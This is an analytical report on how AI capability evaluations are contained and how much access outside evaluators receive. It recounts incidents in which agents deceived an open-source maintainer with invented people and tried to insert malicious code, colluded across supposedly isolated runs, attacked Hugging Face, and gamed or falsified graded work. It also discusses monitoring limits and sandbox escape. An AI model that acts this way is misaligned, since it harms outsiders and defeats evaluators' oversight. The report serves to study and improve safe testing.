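The most serious actions were part of one long effort by a Mythos 5 agent. To solve its challenge, it tried to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but thought several attempts had come close and that alert people had stopped them where no technical barrier would have.

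AISI had designed its containment to protect its own systems, and it did. No agent broke out of the sandbox or attacked the institute. The people at risk were outside AISI, at the other end of a connection it had opened on purpose.

AISI names several causes. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it had to go out of bounds to solve the challenge, though agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need that instruction. Nobody was watching the runs themselves, and the security team's general monitoring took three days to catch the problem. AISI had also assessed and accepted the risk of giving earlier models internet access, and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

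AISI had some reasons to look again at whether to allow internet access. In April, according to its published summaries of its work, an agent inside one of its sandboxes worked out which organisation was running it and identified a member of staff. On 21 July, a week before the alert, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A decision to allow internet access rests on an estimate of what agents will do with it. Both results suggested that the old estimate was out of date, although neither predicts an attack on a stranger's software project.

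### What AISI changed and what it gave up

AISI promised to make three changes before restarting the cyber tests it had paused: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring of runs, and a review of its test design. On 1 October, when most testing could resume, AISI announced that it had made all three with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. It described this as the first phase of the work.

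AISI already used these network controls in all its other evaluations. They are new only to cyber tests, which had been the exception because internet access made them more realistic. An agent behind a filter can fetch only the tools that the evaluators thought of, and if it fails because it needed another tool, the score doesn't show that.

A contained test also can't measure how well a model deceives real people. Criminals often get into networks by fooling someone, so an agent that tries this is acting as a human attacker would. AISI can put simulated employees in a range, but it can't learn from them how often real employees would be fooled. In July it accidentally gathered a little evidence of this (the maintainer was not fooled), but no evaluator should set out to collect such evidence.

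AISI has still found strong abilities despite the loss of realism. Two months after the restart, it published the results from Zero Energy, the range that two OpenAI models solved in every completed run. With a score that high, it doesn't matter what the agents could have done with more freedom, but it will matter for a model that fails.

### Agents that were not supposed to meet

OpenAI had trouble earlier the same month in tests that gave the agents far less freedom. It was running tens of thousands of agents at once on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit one specified flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal service, and that around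 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents were trying to raise their scores. ExploitGym estimates that in 30 to 40% of its tasks, nobody can exploit the software through the specified flaw. Many agents therefore had an impossible task and began looking for ways to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how the grading worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of scope and joined in anyway. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber classifiers turned off for the test.

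OpenAI had received a warning on 4 July, when agents put so much load on the shared service that it failed. The investigation showed that agents had earlier gained control of the service. OpenAI paused a number of evaluations, fixed that vulnerability, replaced the service with a fresh copy and approved a restart on 7 July. By the following afternoon, agents were passing messages through the new copy. METR understands that the service was never designed to keep its users apart, so OpenAI had fixed one vulnerability but kept the component that made the messages possible.

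METR found that a group of agents reached milestones that it thinks even a very long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone. An evaluator who bases containment on the estimated ability of single agents will therefore make it too weak for a thousand of them.

The incident also damaged the measurement. The agents discovered early on how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, and held back only because they thought a grader would read their transcripts. OpenAI was not running that check, so the agents could have had perfect scores. At least 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained actions that the agents had falsified. As far as METR could tell, these were all small experiments. A containment failure may therefore make the capability estimate unreliable as well as endanger people outside.

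METR's account has limits. OpenAI set the period under investigation, and the agreed questions did not cover how well its safeguards worked. Three researchers had six days to review about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do most of the reading. METR says it could not rule out deception in that analysis.

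### Offline tests that were online

AISI deliberately provided an internet connection, while OpenAI's agents found their own. Anthropic discovered four cases in which evaluators believed there was no connection. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an outside partner had built the tests and told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected it to the internet, and Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems.

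Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed a set that also had internet access. The fourth case, from January 2026, was not found until August. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Rep. Lieu's office's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports that Meta disclosed a similar incident in August, which also followed a misconfiguration by an independent testing company.

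A wrong belief about containment also distorts the capability estimate. Evaluators who mistakenly think a test is offline will record its score as an offline score. If some of the model's successes depended on an internet connection, they will overestimate what it can do without one, and they may conclude that internet access adds little.

### OpenAI's pause and the Astra assessment

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or reach the internet, then gradually let the work resume. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In its August announcement, OpenAI said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards and the models' behaviour. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time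 OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety.

The stricter rules also delayed tests. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra's training and evaluation workloads were still waiting for environments that met the new standard, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. That order makes sense because the other work depends on evidence from those tests.

Astra was the other reason for the slowdown. On 7 August, after a few days of new results, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold, a view it had come to the night before. Without waiting for proof, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, and arranged for government agencies and outside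 safety organisations to test it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also told the White House that the release would be late.

Fortune wrote on 18 August that OpenAI had determined that Astra posed a Critical risk, but the company had only said that it might. The difference matters to anyone who copies the procedure, because OpenAI strengthened containment when it could not rule out a Critical risk. It then ran further tests under that containment, which settled the question on 1 September. If OpenAI had required a firm finding before strengthening containment, it would have had to run those tests in the weaker environment.

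OpenAI then released the model as GPT-6 Astra, relying on its safeguards. On 28 September, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks like those in July more often than earlier OpenAI models had. An evaluator who tests Astra or a successor should therefore plan for a model that is both more able and more inclined to leave the bounds of a test.

Anthropic, by contrast, holds that its guardrails prevent the misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By then Anthropic had disclosed three incidents of its own, and Mythos 5 had been responsible for most of AISI's. The tests behind these incidents ran without the safeguards that come with Anthropic's released models, so they don't show that the safeguards fail. They show instead that Anthropic's argument gives little reassurance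 about tests, where evaluators switch the safeguards off.

### Authorising a test

These incidents suggest a procedure for the company in the example, or for anyone who has to approve a hazardous test.

1. Assume that the model is more capable than the tests have shown. The company can start from the sum used for its safety margin, m + rT + u, and choose a higher value for u than it would for a release decision. An excessive margin on a release may restrict a useful model for months. An excessive margin on a test costs a few weeks of containment that turned out to be stronger than necessary. With a score of 46 offline, the company might plan for a model that can solve 75.

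2. Choose containment that would hold a model of that ability, and write down whom it protects. The list should include strangers on the internet as well as the company's own systems. It should also cover the other agents in the test, which means looking for every service that they share. OpenAI now designs its research network so that one compromised component doesn't open a path to the internet. Before the model goes in, someone who didn't build the environment should try to get out of it, which would probably have exposed the misconfiguration in Anthropic's case.

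3. Justify each permission separately. Internet access, missing classifiers, long running times and large numbers of agents are four decisions, and each needs its own answer to the questions of what the score would miss without it and who could be hurt with it. Evaluators should also check that the tasks are solvable and tell the agents what is out of bounds. Such instructions are worth giving but they are not containment. OpenAI had told its agents to use only the specified flaw, and they put great effort into getting around that.

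4. Watch the runs live, and give the person watching the authority to stop them. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaces a concern, and expects staff to pause the activity if they can't dismiss the alert within another 30. An hour is short compared with AISI's three days, but agents can do a lot in it. At OpenAI, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages within three hours of the first one.

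5. Run weaker tests first, with one agent, few tokens and no connection, and add one permission at a time.

6. Record what was not tested and why, and report any run that a monitor interrupted as interrupted. If the evaluators count it as a failure, the model's score goes down because it did something alarming.

Monitoring lowers a model's test score less than its computing requirements suggest. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. If that comes out of a fixed computing budget, the model gets about 17% fewer tokens. In the earlier example, each tenfold increase in tokens added 10 tasks, so the loss is 10 × log₁₀ 1.2, or less than one task. Cutting off the internet lowers the same model's score by 17 tasks. An evaluator who has to give up some realism should therefore reduce tokens to make room for monitoring long before removing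 tools.

However, monitoring can only stop what it detects. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what models can do. The falsified transcripts at OpenAI support this, because METR found clumsy examples and could not rule out more skillful ones.

Weaker tests give less reassurance than people tend to expect. If an agent goes out of bounds in a share p of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that it stays in bounds for all n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. GPT-5.6 Sol went out of bounds in 1 of 35 runs at AISI. A model with that rate has about a 42% chance of staying in bounds for 30 runs. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, evaluators need about 3/p runs with no violations, which is 300 for a rate of 1%. The runs may not be independent, though. At AISI, one agent left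 behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

Runs without incident under tight restrictions also don't show what the model will do under loose ones. AISI could not have used a short offline pilot to learn anything about how Mythos 5 treats strangers. Such a pilot is still worth running because it exposes broken tasks and faulty monitors while little can go wrong.

A written authorisation for the company might read:

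> From 2 to 13 February, the evaluation team may test version 4 without refusals on our 100 hacking tasks, one agent at a time. We assume it could solve 75 of them. The agents may use a local copy of 300 common tools but have no route to the internet. Colleagues who did not build the environment spent two days looking for one and found none. Someone who can stop the runs will watch them at all times. We are not testing tools outside the copy, live defenders, or several agents working together. If the score is more than 5 tasks above the offline result, we will stop and decide again before allowing anything else.

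Suppose the model solves 55 tasks with the local tools, up from 46. The company could ask for permission to open the connection, but it should first consider whether the result of that test would change what it does. One modest permission added 9 tasks and the threshold is 5 away, so a prudent reviewer would already treat the model as over it. If the company will adopt strong containment either way, the more dangerous test would put outsiders at risk without affecting that decision.

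### Substitutes for a hazardous test

Using the local copy of the tools is one of several ways to approximate a test that the company considers too risky to run. These methods fail in different ways.

| Substitute | What a success shows | What a failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network | The model can carry out a whole attack on a network like this one | Whether it lacked the skill, or lacked something that the simulation left out |
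| Harmless proxy task | The model has a skill much like the dangerous one | Whether it could do the dangerous version by another route |
| Component skills | The model can do these steps separately | Whether it could avoid the steps that it failed |

Component tests are the safest but reveal the least about a complete attack. Most capture-the-flag exercises are component tests. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that the institute moved from public capture-the-flag exercises to its own ranges because the exercises were unrealistic, too simple, and poor at representing the monitoring on a defended network.

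Testing the steps of an attack separately can greatly understate how often the whole attack would succeed. A model that gets each step of a 10-step attack right 90% of the time succeeds in 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of attempts if a single mistake ends the attack. If the model notices its mistakes and can try each step once more, the reliability of a step rises to 99% and the attack succeeds 90% of the time. The component scores are the same in both cases because testing steps separately doesn't measure whether the model can recover from mistakes. Agents that share what they learn, as they did at OpenAI, add a further gain that component scores also leave out.

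Harmless proxies work best when the dangerous ability closely resembles a harmless one. For example, AISI's SandboxEscapeBench, introduced in March, measures whether agents can break out of sandboxes, in a setting built to make that safe. A company that runs such a test learns something about C before it has to rely on it. If a model escapes, it needs stronger containment. If it doesn't, the company has learned only that the model can't defeat those particular sandboxes, and the company's own sandboxes may have a weakness the benchmark doesn't test for.

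For other kinds of harm, evaluators often have to guess how far skill at the proxy carries over to the real task. Barnett and Thiergart see this weakness in proxy tasks generally. Making a proxy more harmless usually makes it less like the real task.

Tests on simulated networks come closest to attacks on real ones, and a model's success in one can justify action. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments after the Zero Energy results. The Centre didn't need to see a real company's network breached before giving that advice.

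AISI did not plant a way into the Zero Energy range, so nobody could be sure beforehand that one existed. After the July incident, the institute promised to check that tasks can be solved by the intended route, but it cannot do this for a range with no intended route. Only the hardest tests can still measure progress once easier ones are saturated, but they may turn out to be impossible. AISI and METR both link impossible tasks to agents going out of bounds, so a range like Zero Energy needs the strictest containment even though everything in it is simulated.

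Evaluators want to know how a model will behave before they grant it any freedom, but simulations are less reliable for judging this. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the July scenario in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the exercise, as it had in July, when the targets were real. It also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results.

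Järviniemi and colleagues advise against dismissing misbehaviour in a simulation because the model thought that nobody was real. Their evidence supports this, since the same belief accompanied an attack on actual people. Good behaviour in a simulation is also hard to interpret. Newer Claude models have behaved better than Mythos 5, and according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Someone who has to approve a test doesn't need to settle that dispute, because AISI (2026) concluded in October that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. A good record in simulation is therefore no reason to weaken its safeguards.

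### Where safe elicitation may run out

The procedure assumes that the company can always contain a model somewhat better than the last one, which may stop being true. Evaluators judge containment by looking for ways out, and a model that is better than they are at finding flaws could find one they missed. A stronger sandbox would help only if someone could verify that it was stronger.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) made an early argument of this kind. It treated a language model as a predictor of text and argued that careful prompting could safely draw out roughly human-level ability, or slightly more. A prompt that asks for work beyond any human can lead the model to predict what a much more capable AI would write, and that AI might be malicious. If this is right, prompting becomes unsafe above a certain level of requested ability, and an evaluator who wants to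 find the most a model can do has to ask for more than that level.

The details fit the agents of 2026 poorly. Developers now train agents heavily by reinforcement learning, and AISI and METR trace the July incidents to agents that pursued a goal or a score too persistently rather than imitated a malicious AI. But the incidents support a weaker version of the claim, that maximum elicitation is itself hazardous. Long running times, difficult tasks, missing classifiers and large numbers of agents all help reveal a model's best performance, and each contributed to at least one of the incidents.

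OpenAI is more hopeful. It expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models, so containment would improve as models become more capable. It already plans to have its models continuously attack the boundaries of its research environment. This could work if the defending models are reliable, but someone would have to check that separately, as METR's difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol shows. A defender that is a copy of the model under test may share its blind spots or cooperate with it. An older model that people have had time to study will usually be weaker than the model under test.

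When no available containment is good enough for the ability a developer has to assume the model has, the developer should not run the test. It will then have to set the limit without the result. The company in the example is nowhere near this point, because it could learn most of what it needed by using a local copy of some tools. A developer with a model like Astra may be much closer.

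## Giving outside evaluators enough access

A developer that can't contain a test safely may be able to pass it to an outside evaluator that can. The evaluator also has less reason than the developer to be content with a low score. But it can only test the version of the model that the developer provides, which often has its safeguards on.

### Scores with and without safeguards

Suppose an outside evaluator runs the company's 100 hacking tasks on two versions of the model. The helpful-only version solves 46, and the version sold to customers, which has refusal training and classifiers, solves 5. The 46 is an estimate of what the model can do, which matters if someone steals the weights or gets past the safeguards. The 5 is an estimate of what an ordinary customer can get out of it while the safeguards stay as they are. The safeguards account for the 41-task difference for this evaluator,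 but a criminal might try harder to get around them.

The score without safeguards, 46, is needed whether a limit relies on an inability argument or on safeguards. If it relies on safeguards, the score with safeguards is needed too, and the 46 shows how much capability they must block. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that developers who report only safeguarded results can make a system look less dangerous than it will be once someone bypasses the safeguards.

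An evaluator who has only the safeguarded version can still learn something by counting refusals. If the model solves a share s of the tasks and refuses a share r, then

s ≤ score without refusals ≤ s + r

The lower end assumes that the model would have failed every task it refused, and the upper end assumes that it would have solved them all. A model that solves 30 tasks out of 100 and refuses 40 could therefore score anywhere from 30 to 70, and the company's threshold of 60 falls inside that range. The formula also counts the other 30 failures as tasks the model can't do, so better elicitation could raise the upper end. If the evaluator can't see which answers the safeguards affected, they don't know r and can't calculate the upper end.

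### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two configurations. The system card describes one, Claude Fable 5, as intended for general use, with extra safeguards in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The other, Claude Mythos 5, was not available to the public.

Most of Fable 5's safeguards were visible. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (training another model on Fable's answers), a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, replied instead and the user was told. But the LessWrong post *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* drew attention to section 1.5 of the system card, which described a safeguard on frontier language model development that took effect without telling the user. According to LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash*, this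 safeguard degraded answers to people whom Anthropic's system suspected of building competing models.

The AI researcher Sayash Kapoor objected that evaluators could no longer tell whether Fable 5 had failed at an AI-development task or had run into the restriction. Anthropic had disclosed that the restriction existed but not when it was operating, which an evaluator needs to know to work out r. The affected ability matters for safety, since automated AI research has its own threshold in Anthropic's policy. An outsider checking Anthropic's estimate of that ability might have got a low score caused by Anthropic's own safeguard.

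Fortune (2026) observed that Anthropic had seemed to brace for a backlash before the release but had not specifically addressed objections to the research restrictions. By 11 June, the company had changed course and made the safeguards visible, according to an update to the LessWrong post. They are no longer different in nature from the other safeguards, according to the revised system card's change log. LeoDex reports that visible safeguards will flag more harmless requests by mistake. This is presumably because people who can see what triggers a block can learn to avoid it, so Anthropic has to block more widely.

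Visible refusals still left testers with a good deal of trouble. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, describes how they coped. The testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores, one in which Opus 4.8 answered whatever Fable 5 refused and one in which every refusal counted as a failure:

| Test | Opus 4.8 answers refused questions | Refusals count as failures |
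|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% (2nd place) | 55.56% (94th place) |

Neither science score is an estimate of Fable 5's ability. Fable 5 got 55.56% of the questions right by itself, so it refused at most 44.4%. If it refused the same questions both times, it refused at least 37.6%, because Opus 4.8 correctly answered that share in its place. On that assumption, Fable 5 correctly answered at least 89% of the questions it attempted, and nearly all of its fall to 94th place comes from refusals. The overall index hardly moved, so a reader who looked only at the average would have missed this. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Its score on those questions is close to 0 and its refusal rate is close to 1, so its ability could be anywhere from zero to a perfect score.

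Some testers couldn't easily count the refusals either. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the switch to Opus 4.8 appeared in a separate log rather than in the answer. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, the safeguards affected about 35% of tasks, some of them partway through.

The Batch concludes that Anthropic's safeguards have made direct measurement of Fable 5 impossible. It adds that a score without them would describe a version the public can't reach, while a score with them can change whenever Anthropic retunes its classifiers. Those objections are fair for a customer choosing a model, but someone setting an operating limit still needs the score without safeguards. AISI was able to test Mythos 5 with the classifiers off in July, so the obstacle for everyone else was permission. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, dated 1 September, again describes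 one model released in two forms.

### What each kind of access adds

Charnock and colleagues distinguish access to the model from information about it and from time to test it. They call access *black-box* if evaluators can only send prompts and read the outputs. *Grey-box* access also gives evaluators a limited view of the model's internals and lets them fine-tune it on their own data. *White-box* access gives them full use of the internals, including changing them and designing the training. Each increase in access corrects some errors but also creates risks.

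| Access | Error it reduces | Risk or cost it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only version, classifiers off | Counting refusals as inability | A malicious evaluator could use the model in a real attack |
| The model's raw reasoning | Mistaking a refusal or deliberate underperformance for a lack of ability | A rival could train on leaked reasoning |
| Probabilities of possible answers | Random error, and missing rare successes | Evaluators could work out the model's size and design |
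| Fine-tuning | Missing abilities that prompts don't bring out | Leaked data and methods could help attackers remove safeguards |
| Full access to internals | Missing abilities that leave no trace in ordinary answers | Evaluators could reconstruct parts of the model, or in the extreme its weights |
| Tools, settings and internal test results | Testing with a worse set-up than the developer's, or repeating its blind spots | Trade secrets and weaknesses in safeguards could leak |
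| A month instead of a week | Shallow elicitation and broken tests that nobody had time to rerun | Staff time, a later release, and a model that may change in the meantime |

The model's output probabilities are easy to provide and can reveal answers that sampling would miss. Suppose a model gives the correct one-word answer to a dangerous question once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who samples 20 answers has a 98% chance of never seeing it, while one who can read the probabilities sees the 0.001 immediately. This works for short answers but not for a break-in that takes hundreds of steps, so it would help much more with a biology quiz than with the company's hacking tasks.

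More of one kind of access only partly makes up for too little of another. Charnock and colleagues suggest that access to a model's output probabilities can compensate somewhat for a short test, because evaluators then need fewer samples. But evaluators given a thousand pages of documents and only a week won't read them, and fine-tuning takes time to set up. Time has often been the scarcest of these resources. AISI and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, while the EU Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most models.

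Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three levels:

- **Access Level 1** is black-box access with minimal information. They think it might suit a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk.
- **Access Level 2** is grey-box access with substantial information, for a model that is significantly more capable than the last.
- **Access Level 3** is white-box access with comprehensive information, for a step change in ability or a release decision that depends on the results.

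The levels are useful for negotiating a contract but too coarse for judging a result. Charnock and colleagues' black-box category includes both a model with all its classifiers running and a helpful-only model with the classifiers off and its reasoning visible. The same model could produce both the 5 and the 46 under those two set-ups. An evaluator who has to choose between the helpful-only version and access to the model's internals should usually ask for the helpful-only version first.

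### Testing by governments before release

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release. That is about 20 business days, so the government would have time for more than basic prompting if it got the full period. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that one exists in practice. Developers have a strong reason to take part, because on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July.

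Outsiders can't tell how good the tests are. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported growing concern in September about the secrecy surrounding the framework. Unless the government publishes the terms, outsiders who learn that it has tested a model won't know whether the testers had a helpful-only version, how many of the 30 days they got, or what result would have delayed the release, so the fact that a test took place won't support any particular limit.

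Ruberry reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to AISI, which led to fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models. On 3 December a Foreign Office minister told MPs that AISI maintains strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and continues to test the world's most capable models before deployment (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). These statements can both be true, since the minister didn't say that AISI tests every model. Under a voluntary system, an institute's general record doesn't show whether it had access to a particular model, or for how long, so readers have to check each model separately.

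### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR has had the deepest outside access publicly described so far. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the process. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment apart from free tokens, which it mostly used to analyse the data.

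METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it listed what it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

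The public evidence alone gives readers little basis for checking the conclusion. The main public measure is an index of benchmark scores, which METR estimates has been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Someone with only these figures could believe that progress had barely sped up or that its pace had nearly tripled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case. That may be so, but METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to read it.

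Access revealed information that was missing from the public documents. In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private report implied 1.97. The difference between "not yet" and "about two" matters because the threshold is two, and only someone with the private version could have noticed it.

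An earlier review shows why an evaluator's agreement isn't enough either. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. But METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. Later evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". A reader who learned only that METR agreed would have thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was stronger than it was.

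### Why developers withhold access

Developers worry about security, and evaluators do attract attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March someone stole a key it used to run public models, and that in May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive but regards both incidents as near misses. As a precaution, it gives unreleased models animal codenames and lets only the researchers on an evaluation see a model's answers (METR, 2026).

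Developers can reduce the risk of a leak by requiring better security at the evaluator or by keeping the model's weights on their own servers. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators can do grey-box and even some white-box work under the second arrangement, through an interface or in the developer's offices. This removes much of the case for refusing access on security grounds, though it doesn't protect sensitive information that evaluators learn and remember, such as a reliable way past a classifier.

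Trade secrets are harder to protect because the same few evaluators work for several competing companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company was giving a METR team access like an employee's, partly because it can't publish everything relevant to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) puts the team at six. Sizov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian site InternetUA that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms permit fewer redactions than those for the November assessment, which had begun two months before the announcement and allowed redaction of anything non-public.

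Evaluators can also have confidentiality concerns. Anthropic required all Fable 5 users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation on those terms because it would have had to hand over its private questions. If a developer trained on such questions, even accidentally, later scores would be too high.

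Anthropic said it made the November redactions because the information could speed up other AI developers. Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, asked for the full report on 27 November. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK office, refused on 4 December. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a good reason not to publish something isn't a reason to withhold it from a committee that would read it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

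Byrne is right about the logic, though every additional reader makes a leak somewhat more likely, and a committee of MPs may be less experienced than METR at protecting technical secrets. Anthropic's argument is much stronger for some facts than for others. An estimate of algorithmic progress could well help a rival decide what to work on, but it's hard to see how a rival would benefit from learning how many tasks a model refused, whether the evaluator tested a helpful-only version, or how many days it had.

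Critics doubt that evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill can press for more access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, holds only authority that Anthropic can withdraw, and has social ties to AI companies that would disqualify a financial auditor. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR acknowledged that the need for good relations had affected how hard it resisted redactions, and that it had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It had also let companies withdraw without public disclosure, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew.

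METR has nevertheless published conclusions that Anthropic can't have welcomed, including that the company's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold in July. The pressure METR describes seems more likely to make it leave things out than say something false, so the gaps in an outside report deserve particular attention.

### What an outside report should disclose

A reader can start with the earlier checklist's questions about the version, refusals and elicitation. To connect an outside result to a limit, the reader also needs these facts, none of which needs to reveal a trade secret:

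- which safeguards were on, and whether the model has changed since
- how many tasks the safeguards passed to another model or a monitor cut short, counted separately from failures
- whether the evaluators saw the model's reasoning
- how many people worked on the test and for how long
- which planned checks the developer cancelled
- what the developer removed from the report, and whether the conclusion depends on it
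- which facts the evaluators checked and which they took on the developer's word
- who paid, what ties the evaluators have to the developer, and whether it could have stopped publication

METR's November assessment does well on most of these. It reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between safety and capabilities. It also reports that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict then reviewed the person's work. Access alone wouldn't have produced these disclosures. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, similarly says in EconoTimes' report that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

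The second model in the worked example solves 52 of the 100 tasks with internet access. An outside evaluator with strong containment could run that test for the company. If the evaluator reports only the score, the model seems to be 8 tasks below the threshold. But suppose the evaluator also reports that the model refused 3 tasks and that a monitor stopped the runs on another 5. The model could then have scored as high as 60, which is the threshold, so the company can't yet defend basic containment. The company should ask the evaluator to fix the refusals and run those 8 tasks again. If the model fails at least one of them in a fair attempt, it would have scored below 60 that day, and the company can then consider how much to allow for later gains.

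## Setting the limit when danger cannot be ruled out

If a company cannot run the decisive test or find an outsider who can, it still has to set a limit, so it needs a default for models whose danger is in doubt. It can keep the loose limit until someone shows that the model is over the threshold, or impose the strict limit until someone shows that it isn't.

Anthropic chose the strict default in version 2.2 of its policy. If testing couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, the company would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It would apply the stronger safeguards, then check that the model didn't need the next level of safeguards.

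### What the default does to testing

The company in the worked example requires strong containment at a score of 60 out of 100. The two defaults treat the same evidence very differently:

| Evidence | Loose default | Strict default |
|---|---|---|
| No test | Basic containment | Strong containment |
| 31 offline, plain scaffold | Basic | Strong |
| 46 offline, better scaffold | Basic | Strong |
| 63 with internet access | Strong | Strong |
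| 52 with internet access (second model) | Basic | Basic, until the next test is due |

If the default limit is loose, a company that runs no tests keeps it, and testing can only lead to a stricter, more expensive one. A strict default puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the looser limit. The company can get the cheaper limit only with a convincing test, so a manager who wants to save money has a reason to pay for good tests.

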